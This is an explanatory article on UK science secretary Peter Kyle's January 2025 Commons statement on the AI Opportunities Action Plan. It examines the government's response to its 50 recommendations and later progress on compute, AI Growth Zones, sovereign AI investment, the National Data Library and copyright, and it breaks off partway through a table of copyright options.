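# Peter Kyle's Commons statement on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 13 January 2025

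## The statement, the plan it presented and what the government accepted

On 13 January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the House of Commons how the government would act on the AI Opportunities Action Plan ("the Plan"). The Plan, a report by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence, covering data centres and supercomputers, public data, skills, regulation, AI in public services and state support for British AI companies. Kyle spoke for about 15 minutes and then took questions from 38 MPs. The government published a written reply to each recommendation ("the Response") the same day.

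Kyle had commissioned the Plan soon after Labour won the July 2024 general election. He asked Clifford to work out how government could help the AI sector grow and get the rest of the economy to use its products, according to his written statement of 26 July (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). Clifford, who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, was to assess the computing power and talent this would take. His recommendations were due by September, and Kyle's department (DSIT) would set up an AI Opportunities Unit to help carry them out.

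The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, launched the finished Plan on the morning of 13 January with a speech at University College London's Manufacturing Futures Lab. He promised to take forward all 50 recommendations, according to Research Connect's *Government Adopts AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A UK government press release (2025) repeated the promise and added that technology firms had committed £14 billion and 13,250 jobs.

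Kyle made an oral ministerial statement in the Commons that afternoon. In this procedure, a minister reads a prepared text, the opposition's spokesperson replies, and other MPs then ask one question each, with no right to a follow-up. There is no vote. Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, lists the statement in volume 760, and Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the record, has the full exchange. Of the 38 questioners, 21 were from Kyle's own party, Labour, and many of them promoted their constituencies as places to invest.

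### The Plan and the statement

Clifford's report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), has three parts. "Lay the foundations to enable AI" contains recommendations 1 to 30, on computing infrastructure, data, skills, and regulation and safety. "Change lives by embracing AI" contains recommendations 31 to 49, mostly on how government departments should find, test and buy AI tools, with a few on adoption by private firms. "Secure our future with homegrown AI" contains only recommendation 50, for a unit to give the UK a stake in the most advanced AI.

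Kyle's statement followed roughly the same order. He opened with work already under way: planning reform, the training body Skills England, and the "digital centre of government", a team in his department for modernising public services. He then turned to new commitments. The government would increase publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and create AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with power and planning, the first at Culham in Oxfordshire. It would also seek a private partner to build a very large data centre. Kyle and the Energy Secretary would chair a new AI Energy Council, and a "new dedicated team" would support British companies at the frontier of AI.

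After that the text became more general. Kyle promised to unlock the value of public sector data, to overhaul the skills system and to use a "scan, pilot and scale" approach to AI in public services, without giving an amount or a date for any of them. He finished on investment: more than £25 billion for AI since Labour took office, and a further £14 billion that week. (Later in the session he gave the first figure as £24 billion.)

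### What the government accepted

In his first reply to the opposition, Kyle said the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations". He told MPs he had looked at the recommendations "and said yes". The Independent reported the acceptance of all 50 as fact.

The UK government's response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), has a table that answers each recommendation. The government wrote "Agree" against 47 and "Partially agree" against two, and gave no verdict on one.

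The government partially agreed with recommendations 13 and 21. Recommendation 13 was to create a set of British media material, cleared for copyright, that AI developers around the world could license for training. The government said it would talk to partner organisations and "consider the potential role of government". Recommendation 21 was to explore how the immigration system could attract graduates of the universities that produce the best AI talent, some of which were missing from the list for the High Potential Individual visa. The government answered that these graduates could already apply by other routes, which is close to a refusal. It gave no verdict on recommendation 24, which was to reform the rules for text and data mining (copying and analysing material by computer, including to train AI). It said only that it "has launched a consultation", with a delivery date of the end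 of 2024, which had already passed when the response was published.

Kyle's claim was wrong by three recommendations, though the government rejected none outright. The larger problem is that for 13 of the 47 recommendations marked "Agree", DSIT promised only to explore, consider or scope the idea. Six of those, recommendations 7 to 12 on the planned National Data Library, received the same word-for-word answer that DSIT "will explore how it will take forward this recommendation", with details to follow.

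The government agreed to weaker versions of some of Clifford's recommendations. He wanted a long-term infrastructure plan "backed by a 10-year investment commitment", but the government offered a 10-year "roadmap". He recommended requiring all regulators to publish each year how they had enabled AI innovation, and the government agreed only to request this from those with significant AI activities. Recommendation 25 was to commit to funding regulators' AI capabilities, to which the government replied that departments would "liaise" with their regulators about what they might need. The government also made some firm commitments, including that DSIT would start on a new supercomputing facility. Under recommendation 46, DSIT listed five "quick wins" for the following months, among them an AI lead for each of the government's five policy missions.

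### Mak's criticisms

Alan Mak, the Conservative spokesperson, replied first. He praised Clifford, an old acquaintance, but said the Plan was full of "Labour gobbledegook", which let Kyle reply that Clifford, not Labour, had written it. Mak's more serious charges were that the government had delayed the Plan, had no new money for it, and was creating two more quangos (public bodies that ministers fund but do not run directly). He asked when Kyle would publish spending plans and which projects would lose money to pay for the new commitments.

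Kyle responded to only one other point, the cancelled Edinburgh supercomputer, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money for it. In the exchange on Parallel Parliament, he did not answer Mak on the delay, the spending plans or the quangos. He also did not respond to a request to guarantee the future of the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government that the Conservatives had set up.

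Mak was at least partly right about the delay. He told MPs that the Plan "was ready last September", the month it was due, and it was not published until January. A draft may have existed in September, but the published text cannot have been final then, because its footnotes cite online sources consulted on 15 October and 3 December 2024.

The charge about money is better supported. When Kyle announced the commitments in January 2025, the Treasury had not yet publicly funded them. The only sum in the Response is £25 billion of *private* investment in data centres, and the government left the funding of the AI Safety Institute and of regulators' AI work to later spending reviews. Public money did follow, and the government's one-year progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists £2 billion for computing capacity and up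 to £500 million for British AI companies.

Mak's charge about quangos was the weakest. The statement included only two new bodies. He named one, the AI Energy Council, which two cabinet ministers co-chair. The other, a team to support British firms, started inside DSIT.

### The team to back British firms

Kyle told MPs that Britain needed "our own Googles and Microsofts", and that the new team would help promising companies get computing capacity, data and talent. No MP asked what the team would cost or whether the state would own shares. The closest question came from John Glen, a Conservative, who raised the shortage of British investment for growing technology firms. Kyle replied by discussing pension reform and did not mention the team.

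Clifford argued that the leading AI companies were so far ahead that the market alone would not pay for a British challenger in the next two or three years. Government would have to be more activist, and he cited the state bodies that steered industry in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. His proposed unit, "UK Sovereign AI", would offer companies direct investment, sites for computing, access to valuable public data, help with recruiting abroad and contacts in the national security community. In return, the UK would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. In the Response, the government accepted recommendation 50 and repeated the rest of his list almost item for item, but left out direct investment, which he had put first.

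DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). At first the unit mostly gave support in kind, such as time on public supercomputers for a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials. It also gave £8 million to start OpenBind, a dataset for drug discovery. The investing phase opened in April 2026, with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair. In a speech published by the UK government as *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said an independent investment committee would choose the companies "free from political interference". The unit had made two direct investments by then, the first in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. A UK government press release named six more firms that would get supercomputer time.

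The fund has kept growing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for direct investment. In November, the fund invested in the chip designer Fractile alongside the British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Twelve days later, it invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

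This is one of the clearer cases of a commitment in the statement leading to something concrete, and the result is closer to Clifford's version than to the one the government first accepted. However, the UK Sovereign AI Fund's website, *Backing British AI Startups*, offers investments of only £1 million to £10 million. That can fund a start-up's early round, but it is far less than a company needs to train frontier models, let alone become a Google. The government seems to have concluded that more was necessary. After MPs warned in 2026 that the UK might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology, it published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, with most of the money going to a supercomputer and domestic chips, as SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reported.

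### Scan, pilot and scale

Kyle's phrase for public services, *scan, pilot, scale*, comes from the Plan, in which Clifford complained that government used AI well in places but "at small scale and in silos". *Scan* means keeping an up-to-date picture of what AI can do and matching it to the problems of each service. *Pilot* means building or buying a prototype quickly, evaluating it and publishing the results. *Scale* means spreading what worked to other organisations, with central money so that each council or hospital does not have to start again. Clifford made 12 recommendations on this, including that pay for in-house AI specialists should reach at least 75% of the private sector rate.

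MPs asked fairly often about AI in public services, but rarely about how it would be introduced. Clive Efford, a Labour MP, asked what "exactly" the government would do to help services use AI. Kyle cited Huddersfield, where radiographers had gone from 700 to 1,000 scans a week, but did not explain how other hospitals would get the same tools. When Mark Sewards, a former teacher, asked when AI would reach classrooms, Kyle answered warmly but gave no date. Two Conservatives joked about the Treasury's email-sorting software.

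Results after a year were uneven. The one-year report describes Minute, which writes up meetings and had 1,000 users in 22 local authorities, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into data and was due to reach all councils by spring 2026. A tool to halve the time for simple planning decisions was still at the call-for-bids stage, and trials of AI tutoring in schools had only been announced. The report does not mention Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers that the government had singled out in the Response as ready to scale.

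The only example at national scale is in the NHS, where AI now helps to read a third of chest X-rays, some 2.4 million scans. In the Plan, Clifford used that programme, the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund, as a model for others. It is good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence of what the Plan added, because the programme was running before he finished writing.

### Thirty-eight out of fifty

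The government published its official score on 29 January 2026, in the one-year report and on an online dashboard. Kendall wrote that it had "met 38 of the 50 actions", or 76%, while the introduction to the same report reads "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". The second wording is more exact, and the difference matters because many of those commitments were mild. Under recommendation 39, for example, Clifford wanted a service to spread successful pilots, and DSIT agreed to "scope the development" of one, a commitment that, as worded, it could meet without the service ever existing.

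Neither the department's report nor the page that introduces the dashboard, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), defines "met". The government also assessed its own progress. Number 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's trade press article *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, which described the 76% as something the dashboard "claims". The industry body techUK repeated the figure without objection and welcomed the update.

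The sharpest criticism came from Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School. Li did not dispute that the government had completed the 38 actions. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li argues that dashboards count money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, when the point of the Plan was economic growth. Li says British firms hold back from AI because liability is unclear and assurance is weak, and that training courses will not change that. Li gives no figures for how far AI has spread through the economy, so the claim that adoption "remains shallow" rests on Li's judgement. The objection to the dashboards holds without that claim, because a count of completed actions cannot show whether any of them raised productivity.

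### Who is responsible now

Kyle left DSIT in the September 2025 reshuffle to become Business and Trade Secretary. Jonathan Reynolds held that post by July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and broke up DSIT in his first week. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute (the former AI Safety Institute) went to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

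A new AI Taskforce now directs the strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. This formally puts AI closer to the centre of power than it was under Kyle, but Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found that responsibility for AI was more scattered than the arrangement suggests. The Incubator for AI moved to the culture department, so the people who build the government's AI tools no longer work in the department responsible for getting them used. The business department also has a role in AI adoption, and Ball could not establish how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day.

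The Cabinet Office has since announced or published some of the Plan's remaining work. It announced both of the Sovereign AI investments of November 2026 and took over publication of *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the advice to individual industries that Clifford had asked for in recommendation 48.

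## Computing power, AI Growth Zones and energy

The most measurable promise in Kyle's statement was a twentyfold increase in compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. He called it "sovereign AI compute capacity" in his prepared text and "public compute" later in the session. Clifford's recommendation 2 was narrower. It covered only the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and small firms can use free of charge, while public compute also includes other machines, such as the Met Office's. The government settled on Clifford's version in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, a few months later than promised.

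### The twentyfold target

DSIT aims to expand the AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. "AI" here means that the calculations are low-precision, which makes them faster and is accurate enough for AI models but not for many scientific simulations. A machine can therefore reach 21 AI exaFLOPS without being an exascale computer in the usual sense.

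The baseline for "20 times" is the 2025 figure of 21 exaFLOPS, since 20 times that is 420. Most of that capacity was not yet running when Kyle spoke in January 2025. A UK government infographic gives the 2024 figure as 2 exaFLOPS. Twenty times that would have been only 40, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol took the country more than halfway there when it opened in July 2025. Measured from 2024, the target is a 210-fold increase. The government deserves some credit for choosing the harder baseline, but its one-year report also listed Isambard-AI as progress towards the twentyfold increase, even though the baseline already includes it.

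Capacity has grown little since then. Narayan's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, the AIRR's Cambridge machine, in April 2026, the same numbers as at the July 2025 launch. The next increase was due at Cambridge, where ministers promised £36 million to raise capacity sixfold by spring 2026, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). In late July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as the AIRR's current machines, and described a further Cambridge supercomputer, Zenith, as funded. The last official total is therefore still 21 exaFLOPS. Even if Dawn's chips were as fast as Isambard-AI's, a sixfold increase in Dawn's capacity would not quite double the AIRR's total.

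Most of the growth in capacity will have to come late. DSIT plans to add cloud capacity and a new £750 million machine that combines standard AI chips with newer designs specialised for running models. The first phase should open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30, but DSIT was still looking for a host site in August 2026. The budget will also be enough only if computing gets much cheaper. The first stage of the AIRR cost £250 million, or about £12 million per exaFLOPS. If the "over £1 billion" in the roadmap has to cover the other 399 exaFLOPS, each can cost only about £2.5 million. More would be available for each if the £750 million for the new machine is additional, and newer chips offer more calculations per pound, partly by using even less precise arithmetic.

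The existing machines are well used. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation for the government by the consultants London Economics, who found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the AIRR. About two-fifths of users credited it with new products, services or other innovations. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that it was starting to fall short as start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI fund began using it. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

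A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that UK demand for AI compute would rise from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly a thirtyfold increase. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute. That share is hard to reconcile with its estimate of current demand, because all the AIRR's chips running non-stop for a year would supply about 57 million chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. The 15% probably reflects which facilities the survey's respondents use, and Technopolis warned that users of national facilities were over-represented among them. Even if the AIRR grew twentyfold, it would remain a resource for research, and private data centres would do nearly all of the country's AI computing.

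### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Several MPs raised the supercomputer that Kyle had cancelled. In October 2023 the Conservative government announced an £800 million exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh, and it promised another £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Labour shelved both in August 2024. Mak accused Kyle of cutting £1.3 billion, and Saqib Bhatti, another Conservative, called the new compute plans a U-turn. Chris Law of the SNP asked whether the new supercomputer would be in Edinburgh.

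Kyle gave Bhatti and Law the same answer he gave Mak, that there had never been any money to cut. He called the project "a fraud committed on the scientific community of our country" (Parallel Parliament).

The available spending record favours Kyle's account of the funding. According to The Herald, DSIT said in August 2024 that the previous government's spending plans contained no new funding for either project. DSIT is Kyle's own department, but the Conservative reply did not identify a budget line. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* quotes a Conservative who cited a record £20 billion for research, a manifesto promise to raise it by a tenth, and officials' advice that the department would probably underspend that year. None of these is an allocation of £800 million. The manifesto promise depended on winning the election, and one year's underspend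 could not pay for a machine that takes several years to build.

Kyle exaggerated in saying that the project "never existed", a claim he had already made to a parliamentary committee in November 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The university had spent £31 million on a new wing to house the computer, Data Center Dynamics reported. Mak exaggerated too, since Labour kept £300 million of AIRR funding that was already in place. Mak also told MPs that Clifford's report supported the exascale machine, but techUK complained that the call for a twentyfold increase did not mention it.

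Gilbert, who represents Edinburgh North and Leith, was less critical. She accepted that Labour had needed to cancel unfunded projects, and asked Kyle to bring the exascale plan forward within six months. He promised only that any machine he announced would be "fully costed" and "fully funded". She got most of what she wanted in June 2025, when the government chose Edinburgh for a new national supercomputer and set aside up to £750 million. That is £50 million less than the Conservatives had announced. DSIT did not commit to exascale, but it projected a capacity that would have ranked among the world's top five in 2025.

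The project is under way but behind schedule. The Conservatives' machine was due in 2025, and DSIT planned to have the current one online in 2027. The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, began procurement at the end of July 2026, expects to announce the winner in early 2027 and plans to open the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that builders have finished the steel frame.

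Kyle told Law that he had extended the life of Edinburgh's supercomputer, ARCHER2, to reassure scientists while he worked on a strategy. The extension ran only to November 2026, so the delay means that ARCHER2 closes more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, is not a neutral party, but the dates support his complaint that the decision to close it is "inexplicable".

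### How an AI Growth Zone works

Public machines were the smaller part of Kyle's infrastructure plan. For the private data centres that will supply most of the country's compute, he proposed AI Growth Zones. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. An area applies. The government considers its plans for local growth and, with the National Energy System Operator, whether the site could get enough electricity. By July 2025 DSIT wanted each of its main sites to be able to support at least 500 megawatts (MW) of demand by 2030.
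2. Ministers designate the zone. This does not grant planning permission or build a power line.
3. A Delivery Unit in government helps the developer to get a grid connection and find customers. Zones in Scotland and North East England also get cheaper electricity, and DSIT wants some sites to generate or store their own.
4. The developer gets planning permission, if it does not already have it. The government's planning reforms cover English authorities, while in Scotland and Wales it has to work with the devolved governments, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* explains.
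5. Private investors pay for the data centre. The state adds £5 million per zone to encourage local use of AI, and sometimes guarantees loans.

Kyle could not give MPs much of this in January 2025. When Andrew Cooper, a Labour MP, asked how soon zones would be running, Kyle said only that details of how to apply would follow in the coming weeks. He told the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, Victoria Collins, that places which had lost their industry should benefit the most. Culham, the first zone, was an odd choice by that standard because it is in Oxfordshire, which has one of the strongest research economies in the country. The government chose Culham before it had a selection process.

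Culham had publicly controlled land at the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which researches fusion power. Kyle said the government would seek a private partner for a data centre of 100 MW, rising to 500 MW. The plan appealed partly because the partner would provide secure computing capacity for the public sector. In its written Response, the UK government made the zone "subject to the agreement of a public-private partnership" and said the search for a partner would begin in spring 2025. A year after the statement, the government counted Oxfordshire among its five designated zones, but did not name a partner for Culham in its progress report or say that any of the 100 MW had been built. By then, the pilot had fallen behind some of the later zones.

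The North East zone, which the government announced in September 2025, covers the former Blyth power station and Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, according to Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East*. The investment firm Blackstone owns the developer at Blyth. Wales has two zones. The southern one includes Bridgend, where Vantage Data Centres is the developer, and the northern one is near the planned site of new nuclear reactors.

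Gordon McKee, a Labour MP from Glasgow, asked Kyle to make sure that one zone was in Scotland, arguing that it had plenty of energy and cold weather. Kyle replied that he wanted every part of the UK to benefit. Ministers designated Lanarkshire a year later, on 29 January 2026. DataVita, a British firm, and CoreWeave, an American one, plan up to 500 MW of computing there. UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) gives the expected private investment as £8.2 billion. The first large financing, £300 million to expand one data centre and build a second, followed in August, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). The state-owned National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of this financing, which is less than 4% of the expected total. DataVita said that work on site was well advanced.

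### Pledged, estimated and spent

Kyle gave two totals for AI investment under Labour, £25 billion and £24 billion. The £25 billion matches the Response. The £24 billion, which he gave when Jim Allister asked whether Britain needed Ireland's low corporation tax, looks like a slip. Kyle said the government had "attracted" the investment, but the Response describes it only as investment that companies had announced since July 2024. Vantage planned to spend over £12 billion of the £14 billion that companies committed that week.

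The totals have kept rising. In July 2025 DSIT claimed £44 billion over 12 months, and by January 2026 the government had counted £68 billion "pledged" since the previous January. None of these totals measures money spent, though the wording can suggest otherwise. In the one-year report, the government described the five zones as "generating £28.2 billion in investment", but ministers told Parliament the same day that they expected at least £28 billion.

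Some of the announced money had not been offered by any investor. When the government designated the North East zone, the North East Combined Authority said in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* that Blackstone had committed £10 billion and that the zone had the potential for £20 billion more. Spotlight on Corruption, the anti-corruption group that published *Zoned Out* (2026), asked about the £20 billion in a freedom of information request. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a Substack article whose author advised on the group's report, DSIT replied that the figure was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

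The government appears to have since dropped the figure. Blackstone's £10 billion, Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion and the North East's extra £20 billion add up to more than £38 billion, well above the £28.2 billion the government now gives for all five zones. EuropeanPowell adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the designation, and that no more were planned. If so, most of the Blyth investment would probably have come without a zone, although help with power could still determine how quickly the developers build.

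### Finding the electricity

Five MPs pressed Kyle on energy. Mak asked for an assurance that the AI sector would have reliable power, but Kyle did not give one. Gagan Mohindra, a Conservative, was worried about a proposed data centre on green belt land at Kings Langley, where he said there was no suitable energy supply nearby. He asked how Kyle would avoid "white elephants in the wrong places". Catherine Atkinson and Jonathan Brash, both Labour, argued for small modular reactors, nuclear plants that companies would build largely in factories. Atkinson promoted Rolls-Royce in Derby, and Brash proposed Hartlepool as a site. Joe Powell, also Labour, asked how Kyle would speed up planning and confront people who tried to block new infrastructure.

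Kyle assured Mohindra that planners would now take data centres' energy needs into account, and promised Powell the biggest planning reform in a generation. He told Atkinson that the new AI Energy Council would consider reactors. He did not say how much electricity his plans would need.

At its full size of 500 MW, the Culham site would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it ran constantly. That would add about 1.5% to UK electricity demand, which is roughly 300 TWh a year. DSIT forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times what it had in 2025. Running constantly, 6 gigawatts of data centres would use about 53 TWh a year, or a sixth of current demand. Actual use would be lower because data centres do not run at full power all the time. Public supercomputers need far less power than these sites, and the new Edinburgh machine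 will have 24 MW available.

The AI Energy Council was the government's main answer to the energy problem, but it has few public results. Its members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. Its task was to give advice, which makes its results hard to trace. The government introduced electricity discounts and changes to grid access for the zones, but the infrastructure chapter of the one-year report does not credit them to the council. The council's working group on sustainability had met once by July 2026.

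In its one-year report, the government cites "the new Small Modular Reactors in North Wales" as a way of powering the zones sustainably, but nobody has built them yet. They may well suit data centres, which need steady power, but they are very unlikely to help with a target for 2030. Until they are running, the zones will depend on the grid, renewables and whatever developers can generate on site.

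### Speed and consultation

The government's case for building quickly is that large data centres have long lead times, since each needs land, a grid upgrade and billions of pounds. DSIT warned in the roadmap that the UK could come to rely on foreign infrastructure while other countries built campuses of more than a gigawatt. Kyle told MPs that his reforms would get "shovels" into the ground fast. His successor, Kendall, set a slightly more modest goal in January 2026, saying that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the size or number of its data centres, The Stack reported.

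Spotlight on Corruption objects that the government has moved too quickly and consulted mainly businesses. It found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas as AI Growth Zones, and no environmental organisations. The government held no national consultation on the zones and has not published a national assessment of their environmental and social effects. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and data centres until there are strict rules for them.

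Local people mostly heard from the developers. EuropeanPowell reports that the data centre company QTS sent out 115,000 leaflets in the North East, and that Vantage asked residents of Bridgend why they thought data centres were important to Wales. Half of the ten councils and devolved governments affected by the zones had no contact with DSIT's ministers or most senior officials before designation, apart from their formal applications.

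Meeting counts show who had access but do not show who changed the policy, and ministers could hardly design a scheme for private data centres without talking to the firms that build them. Residents can object when a developer applies for planning permission, but a council considers one project at a time and cannot decide whether the country should have 6 gigawatts of data centres or where they should go. According to Spotlight on Corruption, significant consultations on national strategies were held in Germany, Canada and Ireland, which Allister had cited to Kyle as a success at attracting data centres.

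A pause could make developers lose their place in the queue for power or finance, and they may then build elsewhere. The case for publishing the environmental assessments is much stronger than the case for a pause, because the government could publish them while construction continues. The need for speed therefore does not explain why it has not published them.

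## Public data and copyright

Kyle promised much less on data than on computing power. His prepared text had one sentence on data, which said that the government would "safely unlock the value of public sector data assets". It did not mention copyright, but five MPs asked him about it.

### The plan for a National Data Library

The government meant to unlock the data through the National Data Library, a planned system for giving researchers and firms controlled access to public sector data. In the Plan, Clifford argued that data is particularly valuable to AI developers if existing models have not yet learned from it, and that public datasets could be an important source. He made six recommendations for the Library:

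- Recommendation 7: choose at least five high-impact public datasets to open to AI researchers and companies. For very sensitive data, the government could explore synthetic versions, which are artificial records that imitate the real ones.
- Recommendation 8: decide what data the state ought to collect, and invite researchers and firms to propose new datasets.
- Recommendation 9: publish guidelines for releasing open data in a form that AI developers can use.
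- Recommendation 10: offer access to data together with time on public supercomputers, to attract researchers and start-ups to the UK.
- Recommendation 11: build better systems for collecting public data, and pay for valuable new datasets.
- Recommendation 12: reward universities and companies for opening up data of their own.

The UK government agreed only to explore all six. In the Response it promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" without describing any. It also did not say which datasets it would release, who could use them or whether companies would pay, although Clifford had asked it to think carefully about what the data was worth. Further details were due by summer 2025.

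Collins told Kyle that the Library would be a major shift in how the state handles data, and asked how he would ensure safeguards and keep public confidence. She quoted a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, that a failure of public confidence would be the biggest obstacle to the technology. Kyle agreed that trust was "incredibly important" and committed to having "safety assured from the outset", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He did not name a safeguard or mention the Library in his reply.

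Florence Eshalomi, a Labour MP from south London, said that some communities, particularly black and minority ethnic ones, worried about what their data would be used for, and asked how Kyle would work with them. He replied that he would build equity into the government's policies from the start, and that some communities needed "to be taken on a longer journey and to be more reassured". This treats distrust mainly as a lack of reassurance. Kyle did not say who could see the data or for what purpose, and how it is used depends on both.

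### What the Library had opened by late 2026

In the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, ministers were still promising to set out more details that spring. They had given the Library over £100 million and spent 2025 researching what it should be. The OECD records that they consulted more than 200 organisations and awarded a £650,000 contract to design its architecture.

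By January the government had also launched five "kickstarter" projects. Three explored whether combining existing records could help public services find households that need help with energy bills, spare people with long-term illnesses from repeating themselves to different agencies, and match social care to local demand. The other two were closer to what Clifford had in mind. One would prepare legal data from the National Archives for AI systems that advise small businesses, and the other would combine Met Office data with AI tools and computing time. All five were trials, and none had yet produced a dataset that a developer could use.

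Progress on the six recommendations was mixed. The government had published the guidelines Clifford wanted under recommendation 9 and opened a survey asking innovators which data they needed, which partly meets recommendation 8. It had made less progress on recommendation 7. In its one-year report, it gave two examples of high-impact datasets it had begun to unlock. One was a store of curriculum materials for education companies, which had launched in September 2024, before Clifford finished the Plan. The other was the Health Data Research Service, a single secure access point for health data, to which the government and the Wellcome Trust have committed up to £600 million. The service was due to begin work by December 2026 and to be fully running in December 2030. It is separate from the Library but will work with it.

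The National Data Library launched in June 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reported the official description, "a single trusted gateway" to high-quality public data. O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, instead described it as a rebrand of data.gov.uk, the government's long-neglected website for open data. According to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*, the site dates from 2010 and now consists of some new pages and the old directory.

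*The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) shows that by October the site's staff had published over 70 pages grouping widely used datasets by theme and had removed more than 60,000 broken links from the directory. This work is useful, but most of it makes already public data easier to find. The roadmap lists helping users with anything "beyond open data" under "Later", a heading for aims that the government has not confirmed as commitments. Hosting data and requiring departments to publish it are out of scope for now. The Library is therefore still a catalogue, while Clifford wanted an institution that would create and open up new data.

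Open data carries few privacy risks, so Collins's question has not yet arisen in practice for the Library, but it has for the pilots. The pilot announced with the launch connects children's health, education and childcare records in Hammersmith, Leeds and Liverpool, so that doctors and teachers can spot children who need help. The government has commissioned research on public attitudes and appointed an advisory group that includes people from civil society. The government did not mention work with minority communities in the January update or the October roadmap.

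The government answered "Partially agree" to recommendation 13, for a collection of British media that developers could license, but the proposal progressed further than that response suggested. In June 2025 ministers announced the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where cultural institutions can sell or license digital copies of their collections. By January 2026 it was being piloted with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, both of which Clifford had proposed as partners. The Exchange depends on developers needing permission to use the material, a requirement that recommendation 24 called into question.

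### Copyright law and the four options

Training a model normally involves copying the works it learns from, and copying a work without permission infringes copyright unless the law makes an exception. In January 2025 the UK's exception for text and data mining covered only non-commercial research (Mishcon de Reya, *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). The Conservatives had abandoned a plan to extend it to all uses, and had also failed to broker a voluntary agreement between the AI and creative industries.

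In the EU, by contrast, developers may mine works for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has opted out. Clifford's recommendation 24 was to make the UK regime "at least as competitive as the EU". He argued that uncertainty about the law was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries.

The government had begun a ten-week consultation the month before, which closed on 25 February 2025. It offered four options, numbered 0 to 3 in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, and ministers said that they preferred option 3. Suppose that a novelist has put a whole book on her website for people to read, and a company in the UK wants to copy it to train a commercial model:

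| Option | Does the company need her permission? | What it means for the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law alone | Yes, unless some existing exception applies | She can sell a licence, or sue if she discovers the copying |
| 1: require a licence in all cases | Yes, always | She has the same choices and a stronger position in court |
| 2: a broad exception | No | She cannot refuse or charge for the copying |
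| 3: an exception with an opt-out | Only if she has opted out | She has to act first, but developers must reveal more about what they use |

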